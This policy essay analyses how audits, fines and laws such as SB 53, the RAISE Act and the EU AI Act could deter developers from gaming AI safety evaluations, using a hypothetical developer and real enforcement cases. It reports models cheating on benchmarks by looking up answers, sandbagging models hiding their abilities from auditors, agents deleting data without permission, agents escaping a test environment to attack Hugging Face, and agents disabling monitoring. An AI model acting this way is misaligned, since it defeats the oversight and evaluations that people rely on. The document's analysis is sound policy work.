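An auditor with access to both the submitted version of a model and the version on sale can give them the same requests and compare how often each refuses. Suppose the copy of Wren that Larkfield submitted refuses 98 per cent of 500 dangerous requests, and the version on sale refuses 85 per cent. That difference is more than seven times what chance would typically produce. If the version on sale refused 96 per cent, chance could plausibly explain the difference, so this test will often miss small changes.

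Honest differences are common too. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra. OpenAI ran many of its own tests without the filters that protect the public product. Those tests help evaluate the model itself, but their results do not describe what customers get. The auditor has to compare results from the same version and setup, or ask the developer to explain each difference.

Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that a model version ranked on Chatbot Arena matched the one that programmers could buy access to. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. A developer would then have to disclose updates to keep its clean audit.

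### Contamination checks and training records

Contamination means a model has already seen the test or can look up the answers. OpenAI's Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company also tested the model on two new benchmarks because exposure to older flaws might have affected the score. One is an internal test called "ExploitBench (June–August 2026)".

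In late 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, collected several examples of models exploiting loopholes. Scale AI, an outside evaluator, caught models searching the internet for answers to benchmark questions. When it blocked the site that hosted many of the answers, the models' scores fell by about 15 per cent. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, and some leading models cheated in most cases.

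A test that is impossible to pass honestly gives unusually clear evidence of cheating, because a high score can hardly come from real ability. But the score shows only that the model used a loophole, and the developer may not have been involved. Leaked answers mainly inflate capability scores. A developer that wants to pass a safety evaluation would gain more by training its model to refuse the specific requests in it.

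Training records would show that directly. An auditor could search the training data for the test's requests and close paraphrases, then check when the developer added them and who approved it. Outsiders learned about the test-like dilemmas in Sonnet 4.5's training from Anthropic, and would have struggled to guess at them from test results. An auditor can also use the records to clear an honest developer whose model accidentally learned to spot tests. Researchers have not yet measured how often such searches expose gaming, and a developer that expects one can keep incriminating material elsewhere.

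### Watching the model in use

OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, such as running code, for signs of misbehaviour. Before release, it replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and Sol each produce the next step. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's improvement over Sol was about the same when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had mentioned a test.

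Serious misbehaviour is rare, so in a sample of 1,000 tasks an auditor would expect about 0.6 cases from Astra and 1.3 from Sol, far too few to tell the two apart. Monitoring therefore works best for common failures. It would probably reveal that Wren refuses fewer ordinary dangerous requests than it did in testing, but it could easily miss a hidden ability that only one user in ten million tries to exploit.

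The developer also runs the monitor and holds the data. An auditor would need access to a sample of conversations, with users' privacy protected, and a way to check that the developer had not chosen it.

New evidence can change a safety claim after release. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations have made it less certain. The change was voluntary, and a company with more to lose might have waited.

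### What auditors caught and missed

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of how well gaming can be detected. One team at the UK's AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which hid their ability on some tests. A second team had to identify those two without knowing how the first had trained any of the models.

The auditors first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They then had up to 80 more hours, when they could also train the models.

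| | Without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging models caught | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Sandbagging models missed | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Honest models wrongly flagged | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Correct verdicts | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Tossing a coin for each model would have produced 2.5 correct verdicts on average. In the first phase, the auditors named one of the sandbagging models as the only one fit for release. In the second phase, they caught that model but lost confidence in their earlier, correct suspicion of the other sandbagging model. Harmless oddities, such as a habit of switching languages, had made the honest models look suspicious.

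In the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the auditors were better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored every sandbagging model to its full ability. But the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters a great deal for a fine but hardly at all for a decision about release, because there the regulator mainly needs to know what the model can do.

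The institute warns that this training may be impractical for tasks without a clear right answer. It also requires access that outside evaluators often lack. Methods that use only a model's answers were largely ineffective.

The figures are very uncertain because they come from two sandbagging models and one team of auditors. The auditors caught one of the two models, which is statistically compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent. They also ran out of time. Later analysis suggested that with more training runs they would probably have caught the second sandbagging model and cleared one of the honest ones.

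The first team deliberately tried to fool the auditors, so the exercise resembles an audit of a dishonest developer more than a search for accidental sandbagging. But a real auditor might have training records, staff interviews and earlier versions of the model, none of which Taylor and colleagues allowed. Their result is a reason not to punish developers based on a model's behaviour alone.

### A proposal for deeper audits

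In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published a proposal that would give auditors much of what Taylor's team lacked. They describe four levels of assurance, which indicate how much confidence an audit can provide.

| Level | What it involves | Brundage and colleagues' view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice: auditors rely heavily on the company's information and mainly assess one system | Starting point for all frontier AI |
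| 2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| 3 | Auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The top level of audit would best detect a company determined to cheat, but nobody can yet provide it. A level 2 audit could still catch a careless cheat, such as a company whose private test logs are inconsistent with its system card.

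Depending on the level, auditors would see the model's internal workings, its training process, records of the company's computing use and minutes of its safety decisions. They would also interview staff. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive files on the company's premises. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking only the ones the company prefers.

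To protect their independence, auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people moving between AI companies and audit firms would face a waiting period. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A non-profit body would set standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat trial suggests that the system should include such payment arrangements from the start, along with repeat checks by someone other than the original auditor.

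Some of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that already evaluate AI models and might gain business from it, which is a reason to test the proposed levels before relying on them. One way, based on Taylor's exercise, is to give audit teams a mix of honest and gamed models, with the access each level allows, and count how many gamed models they catch and miss and how many honest ones they wrongly flag.

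### Likely values for the audit rate and detection power

Nobody has measured the audit rate (*a*), the detection power (*d*) or the rate of wrongful findings (*w*) for AI developers. The ranges below are judgements based on the evidence so far, and others could reasonably choose different ones. Each range applies to a single important safety claim about a leading model.

| Quantity | Current outside checks | Compulsory audits with deep access |
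|---|---|---|
| Audit rate (*a*) | 0.05–0.3 | 0.5–1 |
| Detection power (*d*) | 0.1–0.4 | 0.4–0.8 |
| Wrongful findings per audit of an honest developer (*w*) | 0.02–0.2 | 0.01–0.1 |

Leading models often get some outside testing, as when Apollo and the AI Security Institute both tested Astra. But Apollo had three days and six test environments, and most of a developer's safety claims get no outside check, so the current audit rate per claim is low. The higher range of audit rates is more a policy choice than a forecast. There are few leading developers, so a regulator with enough staff could check every major claim they make.

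The chance of detecting gaming today depends heavily on its type. It may be close to 1 for a switched model that anyone can download. For narrow training on a test, a separate audit might detect about half the serious cases. Selective reporting and deliberately weak testing are much harder to detect without internal records, and they are also the easiest for a developer to attempt. The top of the estimated range for detection with deep access is a little below the 0.86 that Gujarat's reformed auditors achieved, because factory emissions are easier to measure twice. The bottom of the range allows for the result that Taylor's auditors missed one of two models even when they could train the models themselves.

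The ranges for wrongful findings are far below the rates in Taylor's exercise, on the assumption that a regulator would repeat the test, look at the records and hear the developer's explanation before fining anyone. Those steps protect honest developers but also let some guilty ones escape, so a regulator should not expect the lowest *w* together with the highest *d*. If it instead punished every developer whose model looked suspicious, *w* could exceed *d*, as it did in both phases of the exercise, and no fine, however large, would deter gaming.

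As middle estimates for current checks, a developer might have a 15 per cent chance of being audited (*a* = 0.15), and an audit might have a 25 per cent chance of detecting gaming (*d* = 0.25) and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an honest developer (*w* = 0.05). Audits would then expose only about 4 per cent of gaming, and the fine needed to outweigh a $200 million gain would be about $6.7 billion. If every developer were audited (*a* = 1) and audits detected 60 per cent of gaming (*d* = 0.6), with the same *w*, the fine would be about $360 million. Leaks from employees would reduce both fines, especially the first.

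## AI laws, their penalties and the first enforcement cases

At today's estimated detection rate of just under 4 per cent, a fine would have to exceed about $5.3 billion to outweigh a $200 million gain from gaming a safety evaluation, even before allowing for wrongful findings. The three American states that regulate the most advanced AI can fine a developer $1 million for a first violation. The European Union can fine a very large developer more than $1 billion, but it has had this power for only a few months.

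### The four laws

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to frontier models, which they define by the computing power used to train them. All three states reserve their main fines for companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

The table summarises the legal texts, which appear in the European Commission's *Article 101*, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

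| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2026 for fines on these models | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Main violations | Breaking the Act's rules, giving the Commission misleading information, refusing it access | Missing or deficient documents, misleading safety statements, unreported incidents, breaking one's own safety framework | As in California | As in California, plus skipping the audit |
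| Honest mistakes | No fine without intent or negligence | Exempt if a statement was in good faith and reasonable | As in California | As in California |
| Outside checks | Commission may evaluate a model | None | None | Yearly independent audit |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | As in New York |
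| Power over sales | Commission may request restriction, withdrawal or recall | None | Registration | Registration |
| Personal sanctions | None | None | None | None |
| Whistleblowers | General EU protection | Protection for safety staff, no rewards | No provision | Protection for safety staff, no rewards |

Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. They cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They also dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, added the exemption for good-faith statements, and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules.

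New York then brought its law closer to California's. It cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Illinois kept the low fines but brought back the audit requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reports, so the leading developers seem willing to accept an audit, at least when the fines are this low.

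### How the laws would treat a gamed evaluation

The three state laws don't mention gaming safety evaluations, but they cover it indirectly by banning any "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model.

Suppose Larkfield games a test of whether Wren can help someone make a biological weapon. If it tests a stricter version than the one it sells and publishes the score as Wren's, it has made a false statement. If it runs the test five times and reports only the one good result, that is probably misleading too, although Larkfield's lawyers could argue that a summary need not list every run.

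Training on the test is harder to prosecute because the published score is genuine, and it misleads readers only if they take it as evidence about requests that were not on the test. Weak testing is even harder to prosecute, because Larkfield can accurately report that Wren solved 5 of 100 hacking tasks, and no state requires a minimum effort from its testers.

A prosecutor might have a stronger case under Larkfield's own framework, the document in which each large developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. A developer that doesn't follow its framework violates the law. If Larkfield promises testers a week and proper tools in its framework, a ten-minute test is therefore illegal. But the Assembly committee notes that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards, so Larkfield could promise very little. Unfortunately, this gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks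 vague, since a detailed one carries more legal risk. The laws limit this incentive somewhat by making developers publish and justify any material change within 30 days, so outsiders can see when a developer drops a promise.

The state laws also leave out much of what safety evaluations measure. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage. It must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by an unsupervised model, or a loss of control. If Larkfield games a test of whether Wren deletes clients' files, these laws probably do not apply, though ordinary consumer law might. The laws forbid all frontier developers to make misleading statements, but the fines apply only to large ones.

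The good-faith exemption protects a statement only if it was also reasonable, so a sincere but careless claim can still bring a fine. This is close to a negligence rule. If Wren has learned to recognise tests and its score is therefore misleading, Larkfield is liable for reporting that score only if a careful developer would have noticed the problem. The exemption covers only statements, so a developer that skips a test promised in its framework cannot rely on it.

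European law is broader. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the Commission can fine a developer that deliberately or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. Larkfield would be much easier to punish for its selective report if it had sent the report to the Commission.

### Who checks the results

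Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no counterpart to the Illinois audit. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site without taking copies. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer publishes a redacted version within 30 days.

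The audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law's rules on frameworks, reports and honest statements. An auditor could find a gamed result by comparing test logs with the system card, but is not required to repeat any tests. The audit provides roughly the second of the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe if the auditor is thorough, and the first if not.

Under the Illinois Act, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The Act bars either party from holding a financial interest in the other and bars any payment that depends on the result. But an auditor who wants the job again next year has a reason to be lenient, and the Act doesn't limit how many years the same firm can stay, while even Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit. Illinois also leaves out the main parts of Gujarat's reform: random assignment, central payment and surprise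 back-checks. Its fines apply to developers, so an auditor who signs a false report faces no penalty under the Act.

The fine for skipping the audit altogether is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. If a proper audit costs $5 million, as in the earlier examples, a developer would save money by paying the fine. A company that depends on public trust might not want to be seen doing that.

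In the EU, the regulator chooses who evaluates a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can request access through technical means, including the source code. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* gives 2 August 2026 as the date this power took effect. A developer that refuses access risks the full 3 per cent fine.

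In principle, this is a better check than the Illinois audit because the developer does not choose who carries it out. But the law allows the Commission to evaluate models without requiring it to evaluate any given share of them. As in the inspection game, the Commission has less reason to check when everyone appears honest. Publishing a minimum evaluation rate would help and would not require new legislation.

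### The caps applied to a $200 million gain

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune relayed. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, and 3% of its annualised revenue is about $1.5 billion.

The table applies each maximum to the $200 million gain, again leaving out wrongful findings. It includes the two states' original maximums for comparison.

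| Maximum fine | Violations needed if detection is certain | Detection probability needed for one violation |
|---|---|---|
| EU: $1.5 billion | 1 | 13% |
| California: $1 million | 201 | No probability is enough |
| New York or Illinois: $1 million, then $3 million | 68 | No probability is enough |
| California before the cut: $10 million | 21 | No probability is enough |
| New York before the cut: $10 million, then $30 million | 8 | No probability is enough |

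The state laws do not specify how to count violations. An attorney general might treat each misleading sentence in a system card as a separate violation, and a false claim on a public website could break all three state laws. Even so, a first violation of each would cost $3 million in total, or about half an hour's sales. At today's estimated detection rate of just under 4 per cent, California would need to count more than 5,000 violations to deter a developer.

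Even the original maximum fine of $10 million is far too small to deter a developer that stands to gain $200 million. Cutting it to $1 million therefore probably weakened deterrence less than the loss of the audit did.

The EU's maximum fine does much better, but there are two problems with the 13 per cent figure. The first is that the detection rate is just under 4 per cent, which makes the expected penalty only $56 million. If the Commission evaluated every important claim and caught 60 per cent of gaming, the expected penalty would be $900 million, easily enough to deter gaming.

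The other problem is that the fine is based on turnover in the preceding financial year, so it lags behind the gain from gaming when a developer's sales are growing. Suppose a developer earned $20 billion last year but is now earning at a rate of $50 billion a year. The maximum fine is then $600 million, and the chance of detection has to exceed 33 per cent for the fine to deter gaming. A fast-growing company also has the most to gain from an early launch.

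The EU's alternative maximum fine of €15 million exceeds the turnover-based maximum for developers with turnover below €500 million. A company with €50 million in turnover could lose 30 per cent of a year's sales, a heavier penalty relative to its size than OpenAI faces.

A small fine may still have some effect, as it did among American paper mills. After a first $1 million fine, every AI developer would know that an attorney general was willing to act, and the fined company might lose customers. But a paper mill probably saved little by exceeding its pollution limits for a month, so I doubt that a small fine would have the same effect on a developer with a launch worth $200 million.

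### Sales bans, individuals and federal law

New York and Illinois bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement, which covers names, addresses, owners and contact details. This requirement is weaker than a licence because neither state can refuse or cancel the statement if a model fails a safety test. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, an amount that a company with $50 billion in annual sales takes in within a second.

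Only the EU has a real power over sales. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that ignores the request. If gaming an evaluation brings a worldwide launch forward by six weeks, a worldwide ban would have to last 160 weeks to deter it at today's detection rate, or ten weeks if every claim were checked and 60 per cent of gaming were detected. A European withdrawal stops only European sales, so if those are a fifth of the total, it would have to last fifty weeks instead of ten.

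None of the four laws fines, bans or imprisons a manager who approves a gamed test. Larkfield's head of testing can lose her job and her bonus, but only if Larkfield decides to take them away.

General criminal law can still apply to an individual. Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud and prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, and neither charge required a law specific to airbags or aircraft software. An American developer and its staff could face similar charges if they used gamed results to deceive customers or a federal agency. The Boeing acquittal shows how hard such a case is to win when information has passed through many people.

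Stock-market rules may soon add deterrents that the AI laws lack. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a registration statement that Anthropic filed with the SEC in November 2026, a step towards selling shares to the public. Listed companies are subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley certification rule, and people who report their violations can qualify for SEC whistleblower rewards. These rules protect investors, so they would apply only where a false safety claim misled investors about the value of the shares.

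Developers submit models for federal testing voluntarily. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could replace it with a weaker or stronger law. Illinois has tried to guard against a weaker one by accepting compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if the federal law also requires independent audits.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission has reportedly sent developers requests for information and begun to prepare formal cases. A fine would take some time, because the Commission must first send the developer preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

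In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with a high level of hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, and that it was confident it had complied, Fortune reported. The dispute was about how to interpret OpenAI's own document, and the Midas Project could not take it to court because only the attorney general can sue under SB 53.

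California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July incident in which AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI told the attorney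 general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The company says it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

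Some of these allegations resemble violations of SB 53, such as misleading safety claims and broken internal policies. But the older law has an advantage for a prosecutor because many violations can add up to far more than SB 53 would yield, even though the penalty is limited to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. With two defendants, as here, 40,000 violations would cost $200 million. A court could reach that number quickly if it counted every misled customer, but would never reach it by counting misleading documents.

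The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Like Boeing's first criminal penalty, this would only take back what the company gained.

According to the complaint, the attorney general's investigators served a subpoena at the end of September and received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. SB 53 sets no fine for an inadequate answer to investigators, whereas the EU can impose the full 3 per cent for one. An investigator trying to prove that a developer gamed an evaluation would depend even more on internal records.

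In November, four non-profit groups, including Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, brought their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. They want court orders rather than money, and their complaint focuses on AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems or otherwise escaped control.

None of these cases is about a developer gaming an evaluation. The Midas Project's accusation concerns missing safeguards, and the two California suits concern incidents, poor monitoring and claims about safety. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, so the attack seems to have been an attempt at cheating by the models, which the state accuses OpenAI of failing to contain. No court has yet had to decide whether a developer's evaluation result was misleading, how many violations a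 misleading result amounts to, or what a reasonable test would have been.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. One of them said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

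The public accounts do not settle who is right, but they do reveal a gap in the law. SB 53 protects employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators or journalists. A researcher who tells METR that a test result is misleading would need protection from other laws, even if METR is the organisation best able to understand the problem.

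SB 53 gives fairly strong protection to employees whose reports it covers. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The employee can also recover legal fees and ask a court for a temporary order. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Illinois requires a similar channel but leaves most of the court procedure to its general whistleblower law.

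In a letter, the three researchers said they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety at OpenAI. If they are right, it matters a lot, because leaks could currently be more likely than audits to expose gaming. With today's audits exposing just under 4 per cent of gaming, an independent 10 per cent chance that an employee reports it would raise the total chance of exposure to about 13 per cent. That is just enough for the expected penalty, at the EU's $1.5 billion maximum, to outweigh a $200 million gain. If the chance of a report fell to 5 per cent, the expected penalty would be about $130 million, less than the gain.

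### Whether heavy penalties discourage candour

Higher fines could make developers less open. A company that runs more tests will find more bad results, and a longer system card contains more statements that might turn out to be wrong. The complaint in California's suit quotes what OpenAI told investigators about lost control of its agents, and Boone reports that it also cites OpenAI's announcement that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. Lawyers for other developers may well conclude that it is safer to publish less.

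This objection is much stronger against penalties for bad results than against penalties for false ones. If Larkfield finds that Wren refuses only 70 per cent of dangerous requests and publishes that figure, it would not be fined for gaming. As the fine for false reporting rises, honest reporting becomes cheaper by comparison. Some evidence suggests that this works. Reported injuries rose after OSHA's fines for poor record-keeping, and the paper mills appear to have reported their pollution honestly.

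Optional tests are a harder problem, because a developer that skips one that might give unwelcome results can still use the good-faith exemption to argue that its reassuring statement was sincere and reasonable. Larger fines give developers more reason to avoid such tests, just as they give companies more reason to avoid investigating their own staff. Regulators can reduce the problem by requiring the most important tests and fining developers much less when they report their own mistakes.

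California and Illinois have taken a small step in this direction by keeping incident reports out of public records. But developers must report only the most serious incidents, such as those that cause injury or in which a model's deception of its developer materially increases catastrophic risk. Most near misses, corrected scores and doubtful tests will become known only if a developer reports them voluntarily. None of the three state laws guarantees a lower fine for doing so, and any reduction would be small because the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million.
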